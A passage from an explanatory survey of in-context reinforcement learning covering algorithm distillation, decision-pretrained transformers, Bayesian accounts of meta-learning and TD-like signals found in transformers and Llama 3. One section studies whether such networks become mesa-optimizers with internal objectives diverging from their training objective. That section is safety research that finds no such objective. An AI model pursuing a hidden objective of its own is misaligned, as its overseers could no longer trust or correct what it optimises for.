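Laskin and colleagues chose environments where the agent cannot see the goal and has to find it through reward. Episodes are short so that several fit into the context.

| Environment | What the agent has to find | Starting point | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | One square of a 9 × 9 grid | Centre | 20 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door, on a 9 × 9 grid | Random | 50 |
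| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze, seen as images | Centre | 50 |

In the two grid environments, the agent observes only its own coordinates. In Dark Room, it receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the goal. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives the reward only once. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent receives a reward of 1 for the key and 1 for the door.

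Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the grids from A3C, an algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel, and 4,000 for Watermaze from DQN, which learns the value of each action. They also trained RL² on a billion steps of interaction and used its final performance as an approximate upper limit. Algorithm distillation matched RL² on the grids and came within 13 per cent of it in Watermaze, although it had learned only from recordings.

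Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 tasks, one for each combination of 81 key squares and 81 door squares. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and was close to optimal on a test set of mostly new ones. Transformers trained on only 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved a little over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best.

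Expert distillation is a comparison that tests whether the transformer needs to train on recordings of learning. It uses the same architecture and long contexts, but its recordings contain only expert behaviour. In Dark Room, a harder version of Dark Room, and Watermaze, the resulting agent stayed at the same level or got worse. Laskin and colleagues explain that the recorded experts never search, whereas an agent on a new task has to search first. The agent improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where a random starting point sometimes puts it next to the key.

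Laskin and colleagues also prefilled the context with behaviour from different stages of a source agent's training. The transformer trained by expert distillation improved slightly and then stayed near the level of that behaviour. The one trained by algorithm distillation kept improving until it was nearly optimal, and it got there faster when the prefilled behaviour was better.

With algorithm distillation, in-context improvement first appeared when the context window held roughly one episode, and near-optimal learning required a window of two to four. The paper's text places this test in Dark Room, but the figure caption places it in Dark Key-to-Door. A one-episode window still contains most of the previous episode when a new one begins. An LSTM trained on the same histories also learned in context, though less well, so the ability does not depend on the transformer architecture.

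The inner learner needed less experience than the source algorithm it imitated, partly because A3C pools the experience of 100 agents. Each agent's history is recorded separately, so it shows performance rising just as fast with a hundredth of the data. Laskin and colleagues also sped up learning deliberately by taking histories of 2,000 episodes from a single agent, keeping every tenth episode and training on the remaining 200. Performance then improves about ten times as much from one episode to the next, and the transformer learns to improve at that rate. The source algorithm still ended up slightly better, but it needed separate weights for each task.

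### A bandit with the good arms swapped

The environments above draw their test tasks from the same distribution as their training tasks. The exception is a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls, with UCB as the source algorithm. The reward was more likely to be under the odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time during training, and under the even-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time at test.

Both RL² and algorithm distillation learned reliably on bandits like those in training. After the swap, algorithm distillation did nearly as well as UCB itself, and RL² did worse. Expert distillation did badly in both cases.

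The difference between RL² and algorithm distillation comes from their training objectives. RL² earns more reward in training if it tries the odd arms first, so outer training builds in that preference. The same kind of specialisation made Wang and colleagues' networks slow to find the better arm when the arms were no longer linked. UCB chooses each pull using only results from the current task, so the swap wouldn't affect UCB or a perfect imitation of it. Outer training by imitation can thus produce a learner that relies less on the training tasks than a reward-maximising one does, if the source algorithm doesn't rely on them either. However, such a learner loses the advantage of a good first guess when new tasks resemble the old ones.

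### The objection that a simple rule would be enough

In 2022 the researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments do not show a general learning algorithm. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in which square is the goal. Once the context contains a reward, it also contains the goal's position, so a much simpler rule would suffice: go back to where the last reward came from, or move more or less at random if there has been none. Marks added that the transformer probably also acts more clumsily when the behaviour in its context is clumsy, because it learned from beginners as well as experts. He said it would be strong evidence of a general algorithm if a transformer trained on Dark Room could learn a different kind of task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

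In the main Dark Room test, where the context starts empty, the rule would be enough to do well. Every square of a 9 × 9 grid is within eight steps of the centre, so an agent that walks straight back to the goal has at least 12 of its 20 steps left to collect reward. The rule also fits the results on context length. A one-episode window holds the last reward just long enough for the agent to use it, but a single failed episode pushes it out, so a longer window makes the rule more reliable. Each success adds a new reward to the context, so a short window is enough for hundreds of episodes.

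The failure of expert distillation fits both accounts, so it does not help us decide between a simple rule and a general algorithm. Marks pointed out that expert episodes always end in reward, so a transformer trained on them cannot learn to behave differently when reward is missing. Laskin and colleagues give a similar explanation.

Dark Key-to-Door needs a longer rule, which is to go to the first rewarded square and then to the second. Replaying a fixed sequence of moves would not work, because the starting point varies. There are 6,561 possible tasks, but most test tasks are new combinations of familiar positions. If 2,000 training tasks place the key and the door at random, each square holds the key in about 25 of them and the door in another 25. With 18 training tasks, at least 63 of the 81 squares never hold the key, and the transformer learned nothing that carried over to new tasks.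 We would expect this pattern if the transformer has to learn, more or less square by square, how to return to a rewarded position, but it is weak evidence because almost any method does worse with so few tasks.

In Watermaze, the goal can be anywhere in a continuous space, so a list of known positions would not be enough. The agent also has to recognise places from images. The rule still describes the right behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the transformer finds its way back, which is a harder problem than on a grid.

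The results of the test with prefilled contexts, also run in Dark Room, are harder to explain with the bare rule. If one reward in the context reveals the goal, performance should jump to its maximum at once, but it rose gradually and depended on the quality of the behaviour in the context. Averaging over many runs can turn sudden jumps into a smooth curve, which would explain part of the discrepancy. Marks's addition about clumsiness would explain the rest. But that addition brings the rule closer to what Laskin and colleagues claim, since a transformer that estimates how far learning has progressed and acts accordingly is imitating the course of learning.

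Marks's rule explains the swapped bandit result least well, because the task has no goal position and a habit learned from the training tasks would point to the wrong arms. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) argue that memorised training tasks cannot account for such an improvement, and that the only plausible explanation is a reinforcement-learning process inside the network. They are right about memorisation, but a simpler rule, such as "stay with an arm that gives a reward and leave one that doesn't", would also work after the swap. This rule would hardly come close to UCB if the rewards are noisy, as they are in the RL² bandits on which this one is modelled, because it drops a good arm after a single failure. But the baselines did not include a rule of this kind. About one in twenty training bandits also had the reward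 under even arms, so the test tasks were rare in training but not absent.

Later work by a different group gives the objection some support. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) built a simple form of pattern matching into the transformer. One layer finds earlier points in the context where the same short sequence of states occurred and passes on what came next. With this layer, a transformer trained on 100 Dark Key-to-Door goals was close to optimal on new ones, and it needed up to 27 times less data than the original method. Success in these environments evidently depends in large part on looking up what happened last time, although this does not prove that Laskin and colleagues' transformers worked the same way.

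For environments with images, Zisman and colleagues generated the histories without running a learning algorithm. They took an agent that already knew the solution and added random noise to its actions, reducing the noise from episode to episode. Trained on these histories, the transformer with the extra layer became nearly optimal on new goals in the simpler of two such environments. A transformer can therefore learn to improve in context from records of an expert making fewer and fewer mistakes. No agent was learning in those records, so "algorithm distillation" is a misleading name for this case.

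### Decision-pretrained transformers

Algorithm distillation reproduces the course of learning, including its slowness. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead trained a decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best action in a task directly from whatever evidence about the task is available.

Each training example starts with a task τ drawn at random. The example contains a set D of interactions with that task, a query state s, and the action a* that an optimal policy for the task would take in s. The interactions can come from random behaviour, an expert or a learning algorithm. Outer training minimises

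E Σⱼ −log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ),

where M_θ is the transformer's predicted probability and Dⱼ contains the first j interactions. The sum over j trains the transformer to answer with little evidence as well as with much. The important difference from algorithm distillation is the target. In algorithm distillation it is the action that a half-trained agent took next, and here it is the best action, even if nothing in D comes close to it.

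*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), a theoretical paper, covers both methods with a general framework in which one algorithm collects the interactions and a second, the expert, supplies the actions the transformer is trained to predict. The expert follows the optimal policy in the decision-pretrained transformer, while in algorithm distillation it is the same algorithm that collects the interactions.

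A decision-pretrained transformer can use a fixed set of recorded interactions, or it can start with an empty dataset D and add its own experience. In the second case, it explores because it is uncertain which action is best. Suppose the evidence so far leaves a 70 per cent chance that arm 1 is best and a 30 per cent chance that arm 2 is. A well-trained model assigns those probabilities to the two arms, because each was the correct answer that often in training after similar evidence. If the agent samples its action from these probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest, it tries arm 2 on three pulls out of ten. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities move towards one arm and the exploration stops. Lee and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to posterior sampling under idealised conditions.

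On bandits with five arms, the model matched UCB and Thompson sampling, although it was never explicitly trained to explore. It also performed well when the rewards were noisier or less noisy than in training. In another experiment, the arms' average payoffs depended on hidden features that the arms shared, so pulling one arm gave information about others. The interactions in the training data came from Thompson sampling that ignored this connection, but the trained model used it and did almost as well as an algorithm that had access to the features. A method that copied the actions in the data would not be expected to outperform Thompson sampling. The model instead learned to predict the best action, and using the connection improved those predictions.

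The difference is also visible in a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room with 20 goals absent from training. When Lee and colleagues filled the context with random behaviour that earned an average of 1.1, the decision-pretrained transformer earned 61.5. If the random behaviour had reached the goal even once, the transformer went directly to it. Algorithm distillation did worse with the same kind of context because it had learned to produce a better policy than the one in the context, but not necessarily the best one. When both started with an empty context, the decision-pretrained transformer solved the tasks faster than algorithm distillation. It also reached a higher final score than RL².

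Marks's objection applies at least as strongly to this experiment, since going directly to a square that once gave a reward is exactly his rule. The objection does not apply to the bandits with hidden features, where the model has to draw conclusions about arms it has rarely pulled.

Training on best actions can fail to teach a model to take actions that are useful mainly for the information they give. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, the eleventh arm gave little reward but revealed which of the other ten was the target. Because it never gave the highest reward, it would never be the correct answer in a decision-pretrained transformer's training data. A model that fits those data perfectly gives the eleventh arm a probability of zero and searches the other ten one by one. Outer training on the reward of the whole trial, as in RL², does not have this limit.

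The method also needs a label giving the best action in every training task. To test how much this matters, Lee and colleagues took both the interactions and the labels from agents they had trained with PPO on 80 Dark Room goals. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained with optimal labels, and still better than algorithm distillation. Both methods used the same recordings in this test, so the advantage came from the choice of training target. Dark Room is easy enough for PPO to find a good policy when it has a thousand episodes for each goal. In tasks where the available agents are poor, the labels are poor too. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) addresses this problem. According to Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, it does so by giving the recorded actions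 different weights in the loss.

### Longer contexts and continuous control

Both methods were first tested in small environments with short episodes. A standard transformer compares every item in its context with every other, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons. In practice the context window is short, and the inner learner can no longer use whatever drops out of it.

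Ma and colleagues show the effect with an interrupted bandit. The agent makes 50 pulls, takes random actions without reward for a period, and then makes 50 more pulls on the same bandit. A transformer with a short window had lost its earlier results by the end of the interruption and had to explore again. One with a window longer than the training sequences coped with an interruption of 50 steps, the length used in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200.

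Their remedy is a second transformer that compresses older experience into a small, fixed number of vectors whenever the window fills. The agent acts on these vectors and its most recent steps. It performed about as well as UCB after interruptions of every length, including lengths not used in training. On simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the method generally matched or exceeded algorithm distillation while using about 7 per cent as much computation per action. In Dark Key-to-Door, where rewards are rare and the useful facts are hard to preserve, it needed 42 per cent as much.

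In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) instead replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose computation grows in proportion to context length. This lets it process a whole learning history after some thinning out. They tested it on four simulated robots whose movements vary continuously: two arms that have to reach an unknown place or push an object to it, a two-dimensional runner with an unknown target speed, and a four-legged robot with an unknown target direction. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on all four, though only slightly on two.

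More context did not always help. For the runner, only a context with the full thinned-out history produced real learning, while performance with shorter ones levelled off after the first attempt. Short contexts worked better on the simple reaching task, and on the pushing task they almost solved new tasks at the first attempt. The comparison used three training runs and ten test tasks per environment, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Still, the runner results show that two to four episodes of context are not always enough for an inner learner.

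These experiments answer part of Marks's objection, because controlling a jointed robot takes more than walking back to a square. But the tasks within each environment still differ only in a hidden target, such as a position, a speed or a direction. The Meta-World tests likewise vary only the positions of objects and goals within one type of task. Neither paper includes the test Marks asked for, in which a learner trained on one kind of task has to learn another.

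Training on more varied tasks is the obvious way to get closer to that test. Gato, a large model from 2022, already covered many domains, but Laskin and colleagues note that it needed an expert demonstration to adapt to a new task and did not improve by trial and error. Ma and colleagues list more recent attempts to combine a wide range of tasks with in-context learning. One trains on many randomly generated worlds, and another uses a mixture of experts, an architecture in which different parts of the network handle different inputs.

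### Adding values and rewards to the training signal

Imitation trains the transformer to copy actions but gives it no explicit estimate of how well it is doing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that the returns of algorithm distillation could drop sharply midway through a test. They suspect that the reward from a few episodes is too noisy to show which actions were good. Their transformer also predicts the return it can expect given its context, and adds this prediction to the context for later steps to use.

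On a grid world with walls to cross, the average return rose from 0.929 to 0.945, and a measure of instability fell from 3.4 to 1.6 per cent. On a larger grid with more walls, the return rose from 0.865 to 0.902, and instability fell from 15.8 to 13.2 per cent. The variation between test tasks was larger than these differences, so the results are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it.

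Another option is to combine the two approaches to outer training by using recordings as data but optimising for reward. Wang, Chandra and Zhang report that Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained algorithm distillation's transformer with a reinforcement-learning objective and improved on the original method by about 30 per cent.

Training remains unreliable. Zisman and colleagues point out that in-context learning can appear during training and later fade as the network shifts to solutions stored in its weights, and that this is hard to detect from the loss. The bandit example above suggests why, since a model that merely copied its context had a loss of 0.55, close to the 0.50 of one that anticipated improvement. In one of Zisman and colleagues' Dark Room tests, standard algorithm distillation needed more than 400 trials of different training settings to find the best model, while the version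 with built-in pattern matching needed just over 20. Ma and colleagues name unstable training as a main limitation of their compressed memory. Beaussant and Mounsif warn that a transformer may copy the sudden collapses of an unstable source algorithm along with its progress, which is partly why they chose a different source algorithm for each environment.

### What the recordings leave out

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of learning in changing environments, calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable in algorithm distillation. It suggests that if the histories include changes in the task or the reward, the model may learn a pattern of adapting to them.

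Each source agent that Laskin and colleagues recorded worked on a single unchanging task, so no history shows a square that stopped giving reward. If someone moved the goal in Dark Room halfway through a test, an agent that follows Marks's rule would keep returning to the old square for as long as the old reward remained in its context. With a window of two to four episodes, the old reward would drop out after a few failed episodes. The agent would then search as it does at the start of a new task, and could find the new goal. An agent with a longer memory could not rely on forgetting in this way, and would need to have learned that recent failures count for more than old successes.

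## Learning, inference or shortcut: what the inner learner computes

In Dark Room, an agent that returns to the last rewarded square can score as well as one that weighs all the evidence in its context. Their behaviour may differ only when something changes, such as the goal's location. A score that rises within a trial therefore doesn't show what the network computes, and at least four descriptions of the computation are consistent with it.

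The network may follow a rule of thumb that links a few recent events to an action, such as the one Marks proposed for Dark Room. It may infer from the context which of its outer-training tasks it is facing. It may run a general learning algorithm that also works on unfamiliar tasks, as UCB does. Or it may represent an objective of its own and search for actions that score well on it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that does this, and warned that its objective could differ from the one used in outer training.

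| What the network computes | Behaviour that would set it apart | Evidence inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of thumb | Older results make no difference if the last few are the same | Memory holds little more than the latest rewards and where they came from |
| Inference about a known task | Fast learning on familiar tasks; on others, it settles on the answer to the nearest familiar one | Memory states correspond to the evidence for each training task |
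| A general learning algorithm | Performance keeps rising on tasks outside the training range | Estimates and errors change as the algorithm's would, and removing them spoils learning |
| Search towards a goal of its own | It reaches the same outcome by new means when the usual route is blocked | Editing a represented objective makes the network pursue something else, just as competently |

Learning, inference and shortcut are overlapping descriptions of what the inner learner computes. On Wang and colleagues' linked bandits, counting votes for each arm is both a simple rule and exact inference. Inference over a wide enough range of tasks is hard to distinguish from a general learning algorithm, and a mesa-optimizer could use either to find out what its actions lead to.

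### Why outer training favours inference

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that outer training pushes a network with memory towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. Its simplest example is a network that predicts coin tosses.

Each training sequence uses a new coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network sees the tosses but not this probability. Suppose a sequence starts with heads, heads, tails. Among all training sequences with this start, 60 per cent continue with heads, because coins that favour heads are more likely to produce it. The network's average loss is therefore lowest if it gives heads a probability of 0.6. Bayes' rule leads to the same number:

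P(heads next) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2),

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails so far. The network can learn this without any built-in knowledge of Bayes' rule, because the continuations already occur in the right proportions in its training data.

The formula uses only the two counts, so the order of the tosses makes no difference. The counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they keep everything in the past tosses that matters for the prediction. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses but only 11 possible pairs of counts. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a grid that closely resembled a diagram of the possible counts.

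The same argument works for other collections of tasks. If task τ has probability P(τ) and produces the observations x with probability P(x | τ), the expected loss of a predictor π is

−Σ_τ P(τ) Σₓ P(x | τ) log π(x) = −Σₓ P(x) log π(x),

where P(x) is the probability of x averaged over all tasks. This loss is lowest when π(x) equals P(x). The prediction for the next step is then an average over the tasks, with each task weighted by its probability given the observations so far.

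For a network that acts, the ideal result depends on the training signal. A network trained to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task, such as a decision-pretrained transformer, would ideally perform Thompson sampling. A network trained on reward, as in RL², would ideally follow the Bayes-optimal policy, which Ortega and colleagues consider far harder to learn.

These ideal results require a network that can represent the solution and a task that comes from the training distribution. They also require outer training to find the solution, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. When an input and a memory state never occurred together in training, accuracy depends on how well the network generalises.

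Even a perfect Bayesian learner can cope badly with a change that never happened in training. Suppose someone replaces the coin after 50 heads with one that always lands tails. After ten tails, the formula still gives heads a probability of 51/62, or about 0.82, and the probability doesn't fall to 0.5 until there have been 50 tails. The counts ignore order because order carried no information as long as the coin stayed the same. In Wang and colleagues' restless bandits, an optimal learner would have to take order into account.

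### How close trained networks come

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks with computable optimal solutions. In ten of them, an LSTM network predicted random draws, such as coin tosses or numbers from a bell curve. The other four were two-armed bandits, for which the researchers used the Gittins index as a proxy for the optimal policy. Each trial lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per task.

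The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. On the prediction tasks, they gave nearly the same probabilities after the same observations. On the bandits, several policies can be equally good, so Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards instead and found practically no difference. Networks with different initial weights behaved differently early in training but later converged on the same solution.

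Different computations can produce the same behaviour, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memory states, using a test from theoretical computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be translated into A's so that the same inputs always lead to matching states and the same outputs. The researchers trained a small network to find the best translation in each direction.

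Translating the LSTM's states into those of the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse was sometimes inaccurate, probably because the LSTM keeps details it does not need. Outer training does not penalise this. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are the same, while the LSTM may be in two different states. Both LSTM states can be translated into the optimal agent's single state, but the reverse translation cannot recover which of the two the LSTM was in.

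The match between memory states is weak evidence on its own. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into those of the optimal agent, probably because a large recurrent network with random weights gives almost every history its own state. The match is informative only if the outputs agree too, as they did after training.

Within these limits, the results support describing the inner learner as performing inference about a known task. But the tasks were short and simple, and outer training easily found the optimum. On Duan and colleagues' 50-armed bandits, outer training fell well short of the Gittins index. Mikulik and colleagues leave open what kind of solution a network finds when training falls short.

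### Are decision-pretrained transformers posterior samplers?

Lee and colleagues' proof that a decision-pretrained transformer performs posterior sampling also applies to an ideal case. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained models do this in practice.

Their definition is broad. A transformer counts as a posterior sampler if some prior over tasks, together with some fixed way of acting in each task, reproduces its action probabilities:

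π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Here D is the context, θ stands for the unknown properties of the task, p(θ | D) is their probability given the context, and K(a | θ) is the probability of action a given θ. The transformer does not have to represent any of these quantities internally. Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet.

One is sufficient-statistic invariance, which requires contexts with the same sufficient statistics to produce the same action probabilities. In the simpler bandits, each arm's number of pulls and total reward are sufficient. Chen and colleagues altered contexts without changing these numbers, either by sorting the pulls from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with others that had the same total.

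The other is the martingale property, which rules out any predictable drift in the action probabilities:

E[π(a | Dₙ₊ₘ) | Dₙ] = π(a | Dₙ),

where Dₙ is a context of n pulls and Dₙ₊ₘ is the same context after m more. Suppose a model currently gives arm 1 a probability of 0.7. It then generates 100 further pulls, with rewards drawn from its own predictions, and repeats this thousands of times from the same starting point. Some runs may end at 0.5 and others at 0.95, but the average has to remain 0.7. If the extra evidence raised the probability to 0.8 on average, the model should have given arm 1 a probability of 0.8 from the start.

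A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) does not predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in recordings of Thompson sampling.

All the models were small four-layer transformers. Chen and colleagues trained them on 80,000 five-armed bandits, or on 800,000 ten-armed bandits when the rewards of different arms depended on shared hidden parameters. Each invariance test compared average action probabilities before and after the alteration across 5,000 new bandits. Each martingale test used 5,000 continuations of a single context. A model failed a test if chance alone would produce a deviation at least as large as the observed one less than 5 per cent of the time.

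All three models failed every invariance test. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two. Yet GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed rewards, so matching a posterior sampler's regret is poor evidence that a network is sampling from a posterior.

Sensitivity to the order of the context does not explain most of the failures. Chen and colleagues changed the architecture of DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect the output. Sorting the context then made no difference, but the models still failed all the other tests.

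These results refute the claim that the trained models are exact posterior samplers. They don't show how far the models deviate from exact sampling, because with 5,000 samples even a small systematic difference can produce an extremely low p-value. The altered contexts were also unlike the training data. Ordinary play rarely produces a long context sorted by reward, and the replacement rewards were nearly twice as spread out as real ones. Neither change would affect an exact posterior sampler, but either could affect a network that approximates posterior sampling only on familiar contexts. Unfamiliar contexts can't fully explain the results, though, because GDPT's action probabilities also differed from those of Thompson sampling in unaltered contexts.

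Even a perfect DPT′ could also fail the martingale test because of what it learns to predict. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model predicts the reward of the best arm, whereas the test requires the reward of whichever arm the model pulls. Suppose again that arm A always pays 0.6 and arm B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, so that before any pull each has a 0.5 chance of being the best. If DPT′ generates a pull of B, it predicts the reward B gives when it is the best arm, which is 1, and the probability that B is best then rises to 1. A generated pull of A reveals nothing about B, so that probability stays at 0.5. After one generated pull, the average probability that B is best is therefore 0.75, when it should still be 0.5. GDPT learns from the rewards of actual pulls, so its failures are more informative.

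The tests have little bearing on networks trained as in RL², because a Bayes-optimal policy generally does not use posterior sampling, as Wang and colleagues showed with an eleven-armed bandit.

### Temporal-difference learning inside a transformer

Other researchers have looked inside networks for a specific algorithm. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, estimates the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on. After each step, it computes an error and corrects the estimate:

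δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ,

where s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Suppose the estimated value of a state is 5, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the next state has an estimated value of 6. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the error is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4, so the state was better than estimated. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value rises to 5.14.

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) showed that a transformer can carry out such updates while it processes its input. The transformer reads a record of states and rewards and estimates the value of one further state, but it does not choose actions. It uses linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism transformers use to compare the items in their context.

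They proved that, with suitable weights, each layer performs one TD update on the whole context. In its simplest form, the update is

w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ + γ w·φ(s′ᵢ) − w·φ(sᵢ)) φ(sᵢ),

where n is the number of recorded steps, φ(s) is a list of numbers describing state s, and w·φ(s) is the estimated value of that state. The numbers in w are part of the transformer's activations, so they change from layer to layer while its weights stay fixed. A transformer with 15 layers makes 15 updates.

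The same weights also emerged when Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained the transformer to estimate values on many randomly generated tasks, without specifying an algorithm. The architecture could have implemented other algorithms, but training consistently led to TD learning. In a demonstration on 300 random tasks, the error fell as the context grew. The tasks had different states, rewards and policies, so a single set of weights could not have stored all the answers.

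It is only partly clear why training leads to these weights. For a transformer with one layer, Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that once the weights have this form, further training keeps them in a restricted set on average. Wang, Chandra and Zhang later proved that the weights are among those with the lowest possible training loss, and that the error vanishes as the number of layers grows. In these later proofs, the transformer receives every state with its true reward and transition probabilities, which is a complete description of the task rather than a sample of experience. None of the proofs shows that training will always reach these weights.

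This is the clearest example of a network that runs a general learning algorithm, because the updates do not refer to any list of training tasks. However, the setting makes TD learning unusually easy to find. The input already places each state next to its discounted successor and reward, which are the quantities a TD update uses. The result also covers only value estimation, and an agent that learns by trial and error must also choose actions.

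### Matching signals in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of temporal difference (TD) learning in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. In one task, each episode had two choices. The first gave no reward but determined which rewards were available for the second. The task ran for 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven, and the model often found the best sequence. A version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

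Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action in each state, fitted Llama's choices better than a version that considers only immediate rewards, with a misfit score of 2,729 against 2,864. A rule that repeats frequent past choices scored 5,745, worse than chance. Llama's improvement therefore did not come only from repeating common patterns in its context.

Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. One feature in layer 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. It also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or transitions halfway through a run, as a TD error would.

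A correlation of 0.58 means the TD error accounts for only about a third of the feature's variation, and the researchers had selected the best match from many features. Their interventions provide stronger evidence. When they switched the feature off, the model earned less and its choices became less like Q-learning's. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make the choices less like Q-learning's.

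A similar signal appeared in a task without rewards. The model read a random walk through a graph of 15 nodes and predicted each next node. The best possible accuracy was about 25 per cent, because most nodes have four neighbours. Switching off the feature that best matched the TD error reduced accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. This suggests that the model uses TD-like signals for prediction in general, and that their presence alone is not a sign of reward-seeking.

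Demircan and colleagues studied one model and trained separate autoencoders for each task. They do not know how the model computes these signals or whether the same features are active in other tasks.

### The mesa-optimizer question

In 2020 Adam Scholl published notes on an interview in which Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, discussed the 2018 prefrontal-cortex paper. According to Scholl, Botvinick's group trained a network with reinforcement learning and was apparently surprised to find that a separate learning algorithm had emerged inside it. One reader took this as evidence that mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to avoid, but became less sure after reading the objections.

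The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the result follows from basic reinforcement-learning theory, because a good policy has to depend on past observations when part of the state is hidden. He accepted calling this learning and agreed that it happens in the activations, but objected that readers were treating an expected result as important new evidence.

Scholl asked why experienced machine-learning researchers would have been surprised by something so basic, and pointed out that Duan and colleagues describe their result in similar terms. Shah said the surprise puzzled him too, but that *RL²* presents a method Duan's team had deliberately made to work, while the 2018 paper was aimed at neuroscientists, who might well find the result new.

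Others debated what happens inside the network. One participant agreed with Shah and added that the result was not evidence about a model's internal structure, and so not really evidence about mesa-optimization. Another suggested that a simple heuristic could solve the two-image version of Harlow's task by usually picking the image that earned the most in the last ten steps and otherwise picking at random. Someone replied, citing Ortega and colleagues among others, that such networks track the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution, whereas the heuristic would need only a single unit to track the winning image.

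Shah's argument does not guarantee that training will find a good policy. In the 2018 paper's version of Harlow's task, most networks fell short of the best possible performance. The argument also does not show whether a successful network relies on inference, a general learning algorithm or a rule of thumb.

An inner learner can also arise without a deliberately designed set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe a network that learns to predict one long stream of observations. Because its memory has a finite number of states, the network will return to some state repeatedly. Each return works like the start of a new task, because the process that generates the stream may be in a different condition each time. The network can therefore learn to learn from a single stream, but its designers cannot easily control what it learns. Ortega and colleagues regard the possible side effects as an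 open problem in AI safety.

None of these experiments shows a network searching for ways to achieve an objective of its own. An agent that estimates the value of each action and takes the highest-valued one is searching only in a very weak sense. Scholl was unsure what people meant by "search" and joked that he had become a "search panpsychist". Shah replied that if search is understood that broadly, any generally intelligent agent would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, so experiments could not provide evidence either way.

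Hubinger and colleagues' narrower definition requires an internal objective, and evidence of one is still missing. When Demircan and colleagues switched off a feature in Llama, the model only got worse at its task. If changing a feature made a model pursue a different outcome just as competently, that would be much better evidence of an objective that guides the rest of the network.

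## How the range of training tasks sets what the inner learner can learn

An agent in Dark Room has to find one hidden square out of 81. Suppose outer training uses only nine of these squares as goals and adjusts the weights to raise the reward. The best strategy is then to check only those nine, because searching the other 72 earns no reward in training. If a new task puts the goal on one of the other squares, the agent may never look there. Outer training has still worked as intended, since the strategy is Bayes-optimal for the nine tasks. It favors searching the whole grid only if the training goals cover the whole grid.

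More generally, anything that stays the same across the training tasks can go into the weights, so the inner learner only has to learn what varies. Training on many tasks is therefore not enough if they are all alike in the respect that matters. Variety also discourages memorising, because storing solutions takes more space with each different task, while a general rule for finding them takes the same space however many tasks there are.

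### Three distances between training and test

A held-out task is one that researchers exclude from outer training and use only to test the result. Hoppmann and Scholz explain that new data from a training task are not enough to test a meta-learner. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may do well on new photographs of them, but this doesn't show whether it could learn to tell cats from horses. Researchers have to set aside whole tasks, give the meta-learner a little experience of each, and measure how well it does.

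Held-out tasks can differ from the training tasks to very different degrees:

- **A new draw from the same distribution.** The task comes from the same random process as the training tasks, like a two-armed bandit with a new pair of payoff probabilities.
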